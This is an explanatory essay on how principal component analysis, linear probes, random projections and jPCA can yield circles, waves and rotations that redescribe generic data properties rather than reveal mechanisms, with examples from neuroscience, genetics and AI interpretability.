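# When a proposed neural mechanism is only a redescription of linear algebra

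## Patterns that linear algebra produces without a mechanism

Neuroscientists can record hundreds of neurons at once, and AI interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, can read every number a network computes. Both groups have far more numbers than anyone can inspect, so they summarise them with linear algebra. The summaries often have a striking shape, such as a rotation, a circle, a hexagonal grid or a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers then tend to propose a mechanism behind the shape, an account of which parts of the system do what and how they interact to produce a behaviour.

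Some of these proposals are right. In other cases, almost any data with the same correlations, smoothness or number of dimensions would have produced the same shape. The proposed mechanism is then only a redescription, because it restates known generic facts about the data or the analysis and rules out nothing that those facts allowed.

### Two neurons and a "shared drive"

Suppose an experimenter counts the spikes of two neurons over many trials. The variance of each count, which is its average squared distance from its mean, is 5. The covariance of the two counts, which measures how much they deviate from their means together, is 4. It is positive because both counts tend to be high on the same trials. The covariance matrix is the table of these numbers, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

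The experimenter now applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, in order of variance. The method in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) is to subtract the mean of each measurement, then compute the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretching factor, its eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The variances along these directions are therefore 9 and 1, and the direction in which both neurons rise and fall together accounts for 90% of the total. The experimenter could easily report this as the discovery of a "shared drive circuit" that explains 90% of the activity.

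If we replace 5 and 4 with any variance v and any covariance c, the matrix multiplies (1, 1) by v + c and (1, −1) by v − c, so every two-by-two covariance matrix with equal variances has these same two directions. The data determine only their order, with (1, 1) first if c is positive and (1, −1) first if c is negative. With a negative c, the experimenter would have announced an "opponent circuit" instead. (If c is 0, the two variances tie, and any perpendicular pair would serve as well.) For positive c, the first direction's share of the variance is (v + c)/(2v), which equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation coefficient. Here r is 0.8, so the 90% only restates the correlation. Equal variances are common in practice because analysts often rescale every neuron to unit variance before they run PCA. The evidence for a shared drive circuit therefore shows only that the two neurons are positively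 correlated.

There may be a shared drive, but the covariance matrix cannot distinguish it from quite different wirings. Each row below uses only independent noise sources and gives exactly variance 5 and covariance 4.

| Wiring | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Variances of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common input s | x₁ = s + e₁ | x₂ = s + e₂ | s: 4; e₁ and e₂: 1 each |
| Neuron 1 drives neuron 2 | x₁ = e₁ | x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂ | e₁: 5; e₂: 1.8 |
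| The neurons excite each other | x₁ = 0.5x₂ + e₁ | x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂ | e₁ and e₂: 2.25 each |
| Two inputs, a and b, with unequal weights | x₁ = 2a + b | x₂ = a + 2b | a and b: 1 each |

In the last wiring, the two inputs push the neurons along (2, 1) and (1, 2), directions about 37 degrees apart. PCA returns neither of them. It returns a perpendicular pair, as it does for any data. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes PCA as a change of basis, which expresses the same data in new coordinates. Larger covariance matrices also have built-in directions, and for data that change smoothly in time these are shaped like sine waves, as the next section explains.

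The same ambiguity arises with real recordings. Neuroscientists commonly attribute a fall in the average correlation between neurons to weaker common input. *Bridging neuronal correlations and dimensionality reduction* (Umakantha, Morina and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same fall, say from 0.2 to 0.1, can also occur when some neurons start to vary in the opposite direction to the rest, or when a second pattern of joint fluctuation appears alongside the first. In the paper's recordings from macaque V4, a visual area, the known drop in correlation with attention combined three distinct changes in how the population varied together.

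A further measurement can sometimes distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same pattern. *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* (Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira, 2018) compares three sources of correlation: connections among the recorded neurons, shared input, and shared gain, a fluctuating factor that multiplies every neuron's firing rate. All three produce correlated neurons. Under shared gain, the covariance of a pair is proportional to the product of their firing rates, so the main direction of joint variation changes with the stimulus. Shared input or dense recurrent connections can keep that direction near the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1). The paper checks these predictions against populations of 46 to 99 neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that heard 65 different sounds, and a recurrent network with random effective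 connections fitted the data. This account is more than a redescription because it predicts how covariance should vary from sound to sound.

Studies often find that large populations of neurons have "low-dimensional" activity, which positive correlation alone can produce. One common measure of dimensionality is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For N neurons with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* derives a dimensionality of N/(Nρ² + 1 − ρ²), which never exceeds 1/ρ² however many neurons are recorded. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand neurons have a dimensionality of about 24, and a million have just under 25.

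Neuroscientists disagree about how much to read into such summaries. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes a weak principle, that dimension reduction is a convenient tool for making sense of data, from a strong one, that it reveals how neural circuits actually operate and compute. He argues that innocuous-looking choices in the analysis can make either principle appear true, and he suspects that the brain has some of both. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, a study of people with paralysis, explicitly takes the weak view, treating its components as mathematical abstractions that help to generate hypotheses, not as discrete physical things in the brain.

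### Activations, embeddings and the Gram matrix

The two spike counts from one trial form a vector, a list of numbers that also gives the coordinates of a point. An activation is the vector of a network's unit values as it processes an input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector called its embedding.

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as a stack of layers around a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. The stream starts as the token embeddings. In every layer, attention heads mix information across positions, and then a small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. Apart from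 a rescaling step, the residual stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. Because the contributions add up, researchers can study what each one does, and linear algebra is the obvious tool for this.

A claim that a set of activations forms a circle or a grid is a claim about its Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors in the set. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. The squared distance between vectors x and y is x·x − 2x·y + y·y, so the table determines every length, distance and angle, and therefore the whole geometry up to rotation and reflection. For example, whether twelve vectors lie on a circle depends only on their twelve-by-twelve table. Any process that produces the same table produces the same circle, so we cannot identify the process from the geometry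 alone.

### How much a linear probe can read

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations or embeddings. For a yes-or-no property, the probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and predicts yes if the total is positive. Geometrically, training fits a flat boundary to separate the yes points from the no points.

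Such a boundary is easy to find in high dimensions. If n points in d dimensions are given arbitrary yes or no labels, a probe can separate them with weights that send every yes point to +1 and every no point to −1. Finding those weights means solving n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and a constant). When d is at least n − 1, the equations have a solution for every labelling, provided that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from a full-rank Gaussian distribution, one that spreads in every direction, satisfy this kind of condition with probability one.

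Thomas Cover's 1965 function-counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, counts the labellings of a set of points that a linear boundary through the origin can separate. For boundaries that may sit anywhere, *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives an upper limit of 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)] separable labellings for m points in n dimensions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Three points in a plane allow all 8 labellings, and four allow 14 of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different ones. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) puts the threshold for random labels at about twice as many points as dimensions. If activations have 4,096 entries and are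 in general position, a probe can fit any labelling of 4,097 examples and half of all possible labellings of 8,194.

A perfect fit to the training examples is thus no evidence that a network represents anything. Accuracy on fresh examples is much better evidence. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and see how much accuracy remains. The generic argument also has a limit, because real activations often cluster along a few directions or curved surfaces and so may not be in general position. In that case they allow fewer separable labellings than Cover's formula gives, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains, and the exact number is hard to work out. The 4,096 dimensions in the example are an upper limit, and the effective number may be far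 smaller.

### What survives a random map

Even good accuracy on fresh examples leaves open whether training had anything to do with it. The reason is that random linear maps roughly preserve distances. Multiply a vector by a matrix with k rows whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The squared length of the result is a sum of k random terms, and its expected value is exactly the squared length of the original. The errors average out as k grows: the typical relative error is √(2/k), or about 4.5% for k = 1,000. Since the map is linear, the same holds for the difference between any two vectors, and so for the distance between them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee for all pairs in a set of n points at once, and the k that it requires grows only with the logarithm of n. (Random vectors in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular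 to one another, which matters for the later cases from language models.)

Each layer of a neural network combines a linear map with a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The tutorial *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021) includes theorems on how a random layer with ReLU preserves distances and angles. Such a layer preserves them less closely than a linear one does. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) reports that each random layer shrinks the distance between two inputs, and shrinks it more when the angle between them is smaller, so inputs that point in similar directions end up relatively closer together. Both that paper and *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014) report that one can stably recover the input from the output when the data has low-dimensional structure.

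If the inputs lie on a ring, a network with random weights will tend to hold activations on a distorted ring before any training. A probe that reads position on the ring from a trained network may therefore be reading structure that was already there, rather than something the network learned. Researchers can check by running the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network serves as a null model, a system that keeps the generic properties of the original but lacks the proposed mechanism. If the probe does clearly better on the trained network, training has made the property easier to read.

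### Where a pattern comes from, and whether the system uses it

Pernice and Azeredo da Silveira ask how the statistics of a neural population arise, and then what purpose, if any, they serve. For the two neurons, the answers can be very different. Suppose a third neuron receives their activity and responds to the difference, x₁ − x₂. The shared direction (1, 1) carries 90% of the variance but has no effect on the third neuron, because changes along it cancel. The third neuron responds only to the direction that carries the other 10%. A probe for the overall level of activity would therefore work very well on the two neurons but reveal nothing about what the third neuron does.

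Researchers test whether a system uses a component by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove or zero the component to see what the system does without it. For example, activity of (7, 3) on one trial splits into a shared part (5, 5) and a difference part (2, −2). The third neuron's response is 4, and it stays at 4 when the shared part is ablated. In activation patching, researchers replace part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input to see whether the output changes to match. A second trial has activity (8, 10), with shared part (9, 9), difference part (−1, 1) and response −2. Patching its shared part into the first trial leaves the response at 4, while patching in its difference part changes the response to −2.

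For activation patching in a large network, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises inserting activations from an intact run into a corrupted one to test whether they suffice to restore a behaviour, and inserting corrupted activations into an intact run to test whether the behaviour depends on the originals. The result can also depend on details such as the replacement value and the token positions where the experimenter inserts it, two of the six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists.

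Without an intervention, it is a guess that a model uses the information a probe can read from it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states the now standard view that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it plays a causal role. This corrects a common belief, recorded in the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that linear probes, unlike more complex ones, pick out features the original model uses. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A model must choose between two answers, and the correct label Z is 0 or 1. It gives the first answer a score of 0 and the second a score of Z − 2, then picks the higher score. Z can be recovered perfectly from the second score, but that score is always negative, so the model always gives the first answer.

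An artifact is a pattern that the method of analysis produces but that is not present in the system. The right angle between the principal components is an artifact if the neurons have two inputs 37 degrees apart. A byproduct is present in the system but does not have the function that researchers attribute to it. The shared fluctuation is a byproduct if the third neuron responds only to differences.

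To describe a mechanism, researchers must identify its working parts and explain how they interact. They have done this for how small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. One head copies information about each token to the position after it. A later head uses that information to find what followed the earlier B, and so predicts C. Interpretability researchers call such a set of components and connections a circuit. Ablating the later heads in this circuit impairs the model's ability to pick up patterns from its context.

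How a structure arose does not determine whether the network uses it. Training may build a structure that later layers never use, and a direction that arises from correlation alone may still affect later computation. If the third neuron added its two inputs instead of subtracting them, the shared direction would completely determine its response, yet PCA would return exactly the same components.

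## Waves that PCA finds in smooth data

PCA of two equally variable neurons always returns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), however the neurons are connected. When a longer list of measurements is ordered around a circle, along a line or in time, PCA also returns components set by that arrangement. These components are waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

### Six sensors on a ring

Six sensors sit at equal distances around a ring, and each position has an independent source of noise with variance 1. Each sensor picks up twice the noise at its own position plus the noise at the two neighbouring positions, so its variance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Neighbouring sensors share two sources and have covariance 4. Sensors two steps apart share one source and have covariance 1. Opposite sensors share no sources and have covariance 0. The first row of the covariance matrix is therefore (6, 4,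 1, 0, 1, 4), and each later row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. The covariance matrix for evenly spaced points on a ring is circulant whenever the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them.

The vector (2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1) traces one cycle of a cosine around the ring. Multiplying the matrix by it gives (18, 9, −9, −18, −9, 9), where the first entry is 12 + 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 4 = 18. The result is nine times the original vector, so the cosine is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, even though the data are only blurred noise.

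The same thing happens on a ring of n points with any covariance c(d) between points d steps apart. Take a wave that completes k cycles around the ring, so that its value at point j is cos(2πkj/n). Multiplying by the covariance matrix replaces this value with the sum, over every offset d, of c(d) × cos(2πk(j + d)/n). The points d steps ahead of j and d steps behind it have the same covariance with j, so we can add their terms using the identity cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b. Each pair adds up to 2c(d) × cos(2πkd/n) × cos(2πkj/n), in which j appears only in the original wave. (The offsets without a partner, d = 0 and the point directly opposite, work the same way.) The matrix therefore multiplies the whole wave by one number:

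λₖ = sum over all d of c(d) × cos(2πkd/n)

The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, because sin(a + b) + sin(a − b) = 2 sin a cos b.

The covariances thus affect only the order of the components, not their shape. For the six sensors, the eigenvalues are 16 for the constant pattern, 9 for each of the two one-cycle waves, 1 for each of the two-cycle waves, and 0 for the pattern that alternates from sensor to sensor. Slow waves come first because neighbouring sensors have similar readings, so fast waves account for little of the variance. If the experimenter subtracts the average over the ring from every sample, the constant pattern disappears, and the one-cycle sine and cosine account for 18 of the remaining 20 units of variance, or 90%. Plotting this sine and cosine against each other places the six sensors on a circle, which matters for the circles of months in language models. The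 two neurons with equal variances were a ring of two points. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into sine waves, for physical systems on grids of any dimension.

### Open lines and genetic maps

On an open line, the rows of the covariance matrix no longer wrap round, because the end points have neighbours on one side only. Each entry still depends only on the distance between the two points, so the matrix is Toeplitz. When it is large, its eigenvectors are close to waves. If the covariance decays exponentially with distance, they are close to cosines with one half-cycle, two half-cycles, and so on. The first component slopes from one end of the line to the other, and the second is an arch. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, the second is a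 quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

Geneticists encountered this effect when they mapped PCA components. From 1978, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues ran PCA on gene frequencies from many human populations, drew each component as a map of a continent, and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular ancient migrations. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), Novembre and Stephens simulated populations on a square grid with the same constant rate of migration everywhere and no migration waves. They then ran PCA on 500 genetic markers from 225 of the populations. In ten independent simulations, the first component was always a gradient across the habitat and the second a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound or a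 bowl. These shapes are the two-dimensional counterparts of the cosines on a line, and JPEG uses the same family of functions to compress images.

In about 10 of the 45 possible pairs of simulations, the first two maps were roughly the same, although the simulated histories were unrelated. A geneticist who found the same gradient in two sets of genes could easily take the match as confirmation of an ancient migration. The ancient migrations may still have happened, but the maps are poor evidence for them because steady local migration produces the same maps.

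The components can still carry information about the covariance, as they do for the greenish warbler. This bird lives in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the two populations that meet in Siberia, where the ring closes, do not interbreed. When Novembre and Stephens ran PCA on existing data from 62 genetic markers, the plot had the horseshoe shape expected for populations along an open line. The first component followed a bird's position along the habitat, and the second followed its distance from the middle. If the birds interbred all the way around the ring, we would expect a circle. The plot therefore fits what biologists knew about gene flow in the species, but it gives no reason to assign a separate historical event to each component.

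### Phantom oscillations in time

The moments in a recording also lie along an open line. From a recording of many neurons, an analyst can compute a table of covariances between neurons or a table of inner products between moments. If the data are centred the same way for both, the tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of the second table are the time courses of the principal components. Activity at one moment usually resembles activity shortly afterwards, so these time courses tend to be waves.

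Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which traces it to smoothness and to shifts in time or space, two properties that nearly all neuroscience data have. In a commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording note that the smoothness effect was already known from PCA of photographs. They also illustrate the wider problem with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

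Shinn found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. In cross-validation, an analyst fits components to one part of the data and tests how well they describe the rest. The rest is just as smooth, so the same waves describe it well.

PCA on shifted copies of a signal can produce waves, whatever the signal's shape. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took one random, blocky signal of 250 values, made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount with the end wrapping round to the start, and ran PCA on them. The components were sine waves. The random shifts make all positions equivalent, so the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, and the covariance matrix is circulant.

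Much smaller shifts also add components. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, consider neurons that all follow one signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and its own small time shift τᵢ. A Taylor expansion gives the activity of neuron i:

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t) + ½aᵢτᵢ²z″(t)

Here z′ is the rate of change of z, and z″ is the rate of change of z′. If all the shifts were equal, one component would describe the whole population. Unequal shifts require a second component shaped like z′, a weaker third that involves z″, and so on. If z is a single bump, z′ goes up and then down, and z″ has three lobes. The components therefore look like oscillations of increasing frequency, though every neuron has risen and fallen only once. For a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds,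 shifts with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds give the second component about 2% as much variance as the first. Increasing the standard deviation of the shifts to 50 milliseconds raises this to about 10%. A plot of z against z′ also traces a loop, which is relevant to the rotations that neuroscientists report in motor cortex.

Kobak and colleagues saw such components in recordings of 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. Demixed PCA, a variant that tries to give each task variable its own components, found several components for the monkey's decision that resembled derivatives of one another. Kobak and colleagues attribute the higher-order ones to slight differences in timing between neurons, which would mean that a single decision signal could produce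 several components.

### Random walks and training runs

A neural network's parameters define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, often millions. As training changes the parameters, the point traces a path, and researchers use PCA to visualise it. Earlier work had found that two components captured most of the path's variance. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) compared such paths with a walk whose steps are random.

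Their result is easiest to see from the Gram matrix. Suppose that the walk has n steps and many more dimensions than steps, with no small set of directions dominating. The steps are then nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, and we can set that length to 1. The position after t steps is the sum of the first t steps, so the inner product between the positions at times s and t is about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Almost every such walk has the same Gram matrix, and PCA therefore draws almost the same picture of it. On component k the walk follows a cosine, cos(πkt/n), with a height proportional to 1/k. For a long walk, that component's share of the variance is

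6/(π²k²)

The first principal component of a random walk explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve together explain about 95%, even if the walk is equally likely to step in any of infinitely many dimensions. Plotting the walk along any two components gives a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when each of its coordinates follows a sine wave. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

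If a random walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the drift takes over the first component and the others behave as before. In high dimensions, a walk that starts at a minimum and is pulled back towards it still moves away as if it were free, until it reaches the distance at which the pull balances the random steps. It then wanders at that distance and never returns to the minimum.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined two real training runs, a linear model on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and the image classifier ResNet-50-v2 on the larger ImageNet dataset. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with drift, although training is not a random walk, since the networks do learn to classify images. A random walk that is free to move in any direction also produces a smooth curve with two dominant components, so such a curve is not evidence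 that training is limited to a few directions.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a later study of how networks develop, applies PCA to small transformers at 2,203 points in training and cautions that turning points in the resulting curves need independent corroboration. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post about similar curves from random walks across a transformer's layers, argues that the turning points can still be informative. If a process develops in stages, the second component tends to turn at the midpoint of development, which may be far from the middle of the elapsed time. For a plain random walk, the cosine formula puts this turn exactly halfway through the steps. The simplest null model therefore does not predict a turn elsewhere, although a change in step size or uneven spacing of the saved checkpoints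 could also shift the turn.

### A helix in nuclear physics

In one case, checks for phantom oscillations supported the original finding. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons, including binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. The networks learned an embedding for each number, and the first three principal components of these embeddings form a helix in numerical order. This helix could have been a phantom oscillation. Proton numbers lie along a line, and nuclei with neighbouring numbers have similar properties, so one would expect an orderly curve from smoothness alone.

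One check was to keep only the first few components, set the others to zero and run the result through the rest of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy with relatively few components. This shows that it relies on those directions, but not that the helix matters, since any smooth, ordered embedding might pass the same test.

The other check is more persuasive. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and the slower waves explain more variance. In the nuclear embeddings, however, even and odd proton numbers separate within the first two components. A pattern that alternates from one number to the next is the fastest possible wave, so smoothness would put it last, as it did for the six sensors. The split also has a physical reason, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a pairing term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons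 are even or odd.

Kitouni and colleagues then fitted a helix to the embeddings and altered it. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as the formula's volume term would. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, which they link to the formula's penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The first effect is weak support, since total binding energy generally grows with the size of the nucleus and any ordered embedding could reflect that. The second is more specific to the helix. The researchers fitted only the stretch that looked most like a helix, so the evidence that the embeddings have useful structure is stronger than the evidence that this structure is exactly a helix.

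### Evidence for a real oscillation

A longer recording can often distinguish a real rhythm from one that smoothness produces, because the length of the recording sets the period of a phantom wave. In a 2-second random walk, the second component completes one cycle in 2 seconds, and in a 4-second walk it takes 4 seconds. A real rhythm of 10 cycles per second stays at 10 in both. This test does not work when small timing shifts produce the waves, because the width of the underlying signal then sets the period. In that case, the analyst can look at single neurons on single trials. If each neuron's activity rises and falls once, the waves in the components are not evidence that any neuron oscillates.

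The components' variances also help distinguish a rhythm from mere smoothness. A strong, steady rhythm typically gives two components of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, with more variance than slower waves have. Any smooth ring has pairs with matching frequencies, so the pair alone proves little, but smoothness makes variance fall steadily as frequency rises instead of peaking at one frequency.

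How high the peak must be depends on how high peaks get by chance, which analysts can measure with surrogate data. These are artificial data drawn from a null model and analysed in the same way as the real data. Climate scientists had such a test by 1996, when *Monte Carlo SSA*, by Allen and Smith, described how to detect irregular oscillations against coloured noise, which is random but has more power at some frequencies than at others. SSA, or singular spectrum analysis, is essentially PCA on time-shifted copies of a series. The analyst generates many noise series with the same variance and smoothness as the record, runs SSA on each, and checks whether the oscillation in the record has more variance than nearly all of those in the noise.

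## Rotating activity in motor cortex

A smooth bump of activity plotted against its own rate of change traces a loop, and neurons with slightly different timing can together provide both signals. The best-known loops in neuroscience come from motor cortex, an area that helps control voluntary movement. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) reported that the joint activity of neurons in this area rotates while a monkey reaches for a target. The paper has almost 1,500 citations, according to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*, and neuroscientists still disagree about what the rotation means.

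### An engine of movement

Most earlier theories held that each motor cortex neuron signals some feature of a movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand. Churchland and colleagues treated motor cortex as a dynamical system instead, in which present activity helps to determine how activity changes next:

ṙ = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of firing rates, ṙ is its rate of change, and u is input from elsewhere. If u matters little once the movement has begun, the system is autonomous. Preparation sets the starting state, and the later activity follows from it, much as a pendulum swings after it is released. A pendulum's position and velocity trace a closed loop when plotted against each other, so the researchers looked for rotation in the firing rates.

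The nine datasets came from four monkeys, and each covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. For comparison, the study included a leech nervous system producing its swimming rhythm and a monkey walking on a treadmill, where rotation is expected because the movement is rhythmic. Reaching is not rhythmic, yet the population activity still rotated for about 1 to 1.5 cycles. Within each dataset it rotated in the same direction for every reach, even when the hand moved or curved the opposite way, so the rotation does not simply copy the path of the hand.

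### How jPCA finds a rotation

PCA ranks directions by variance and does not look for rotation. Churchland and colleagues therefore devised a method called jPCA, which has five steps:

1. Average each neuron's firing rate over repeated trials of the same reach, then smooth the result and bring the neurons to similar ranges. The averages drew on about 810 trials per neuron.
2. At every moment, subtract the neuron's average over all the kinds of reach. Only the differences between reaches remain.
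3. Run PCA and keep the first six components. The state x at each moment is now a list of six numbers, sampled every 10 milliseconds for 200 milliseconds.
4. Compute the change from each state to the next, and find the skew-symmetric matrix M that best predicts it from the state: ẋ ≈ Mx.
5. Use the eigenvectors of M to find the plane in which the fitted rotation is fastest, and plot the data on that plane.

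A matrix is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions its rows are (0, −ω) and (ω, 0). If ω is 10 per second and the state is (3, 1), the predicted change is (−10, 30) per second. The inner product of the state and the change is −30 + 30 = 0, so the state moves at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. This holds for any skew-symmetric matrix and any state, because the terms of the inner product cancel in pairs. The state therefore stays at a fixed distance from the origin, so in two dimensions it can only travel in a circle. In six dimensions the motion splits into circles in three perpendicular planes, each with its own speed.

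Step 4 can therefore describe nothing but rotation, whatever the data do. Within a single plane, the best-fitting speed is

ω = sum of (x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁) / sum of (x₁² + x₂²)

where the sums run over all moments and all reaches. Even noise will rarely make the top line exactly zero, so jPCA returns a plane and a speed for almost any data. The evidence for rotation has to come from how well the matrix fits.

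A matrix that allowed only rotation fitted the motor cortex data nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix. The plane of fastest rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, about as much as the second and third principal components together. Churchland and colleagues ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, and on others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently, although responses in the second rose and fell several times. Recordings of muscle activity showed only weak rotation.

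If neurons signal features of the movement, their activity should unfold faster when the reach is faster, as is commonly expected. In the two monkeys trained to reach at two speeds, the fitted rotation was instead slightly slower for fast reaches: 8.8 radians per second against 9.8 in one monkey, and 12.2 against 13.5 in the other. The dynamical account had predicted a fixed frequency, so a rotation that sped up with the reach would have counted against it. At these speeds, the state turned through only about 100 to 155 degrees in the 200 milliseconds analysed with jPCA. A rotation and a simple bend can look much alike over less than half a turn.

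The researchers also showed that two rotations of fixed frequency could reproduce the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Each reach had its own amplitude and phase for both rotations, plus an offset, so the fit used five adjustable numbers for each short, smooth curve. A close fit was therefore likely, and this is evidence only that rotations could drive a muscle.

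### Neurons that peak in order

Two neurons that each fire in a single smooth burst, one slightly after the other, also produce a loop. The state moves out along the first neuron's axis as that neuron becomes active, turns towards the second neuron's axis as the second takes over, and returns to the origin when both fall silent. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, argued that the rotations in motor cortex reflect little more than neurons firing in sequence.

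Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed one of the 2012 datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They averaged each neuron's activity over all reaches and sorted the neurons by the time of their peak, which produced a diagonal wave. Sorting would do that to almost any set of peaks, but roughly the same order also held in individual reaches, which is more informative. They then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the average activity of the three groups against one another. The paths were curved, and they stayed curved after the reaches were shuffled separately for each neuron, which destroys any coordination specific to a particular reach but keeps each neuron's usual timing.

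jPCA gave a different answer. On the shuffled data it returned noise, and it did the same on a simulated population in which each neuron fired one burst, 1 millisecond after the neuron before it, with a random height in every reach. Circles appeared in the simulation when the wave started at 50 milliseconds in half the reaches and at 200 in the other half. A 100-millisecond delay in half the reaches also brought them back in the shuffled data. When all the simulated neurons peaked together, there were no circles, with or without delays.

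Lebedev and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, but step 2 explains them more simply. The heights varied independently from neuron to neuron, so subtracting the average removed the shared wave and left unrelated remainders. Delaying half the reaches gave the whole population a shared difference that also passed through the neurons in order. The simulations therefore partly support both sides. Standard jPCA finds circles only if the differences between reaches also move through the population in order, so a usual firing order is not enough. But a common delay can produce such differences without an autonomous dynamical system.

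The two groups also disagree about whether step 2, subtracting the average across reaches, is legitimate. Churchland and colleagues wanted several views of the same process, and a rotation common to all reaches provides only one. Lebedev and colleagues object that the equation describes actual firing rates, not rates with an average removed. For a linear system, the subtraction is harmless if every reach obeys ẋ = Mx + u with the same M and the same input u, because the shared input drops out and the differences between reaches obey ẋ = Mx exactly. If M changes between reaches, the subtraction mixes different systems. Lebedev and colleagues compare this to a weight on a spring, where averaging over different weights or springs makes little sense.

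Another of their demonstrations is weaker evidence. They used ordinary regression to turn the same recordings into a circle and a figure of eight, and it also worked on reaches not used to fit it. But they chose those shapes in advance and could give each of the 218 neurons its own weight, whereas jPCA works within six components and its matrix has only 15 free entries. The regression does confirm that one can read the time since the start of the movement from the population's activity, which means one can also produce any shape that depends only on time.

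### The tensor maximum entropy test

Shuffling is a crude control because it can destroy ordinary correlations along with the structure being tested. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) describes a 2016 study in which Michaels and colleagues found rotations in simulated neurons tuned to movement features. The original shuffles could not distinguish these rotations from those of a dynamical system. A better null model would keep the simple features of the data and remove only the rotation.

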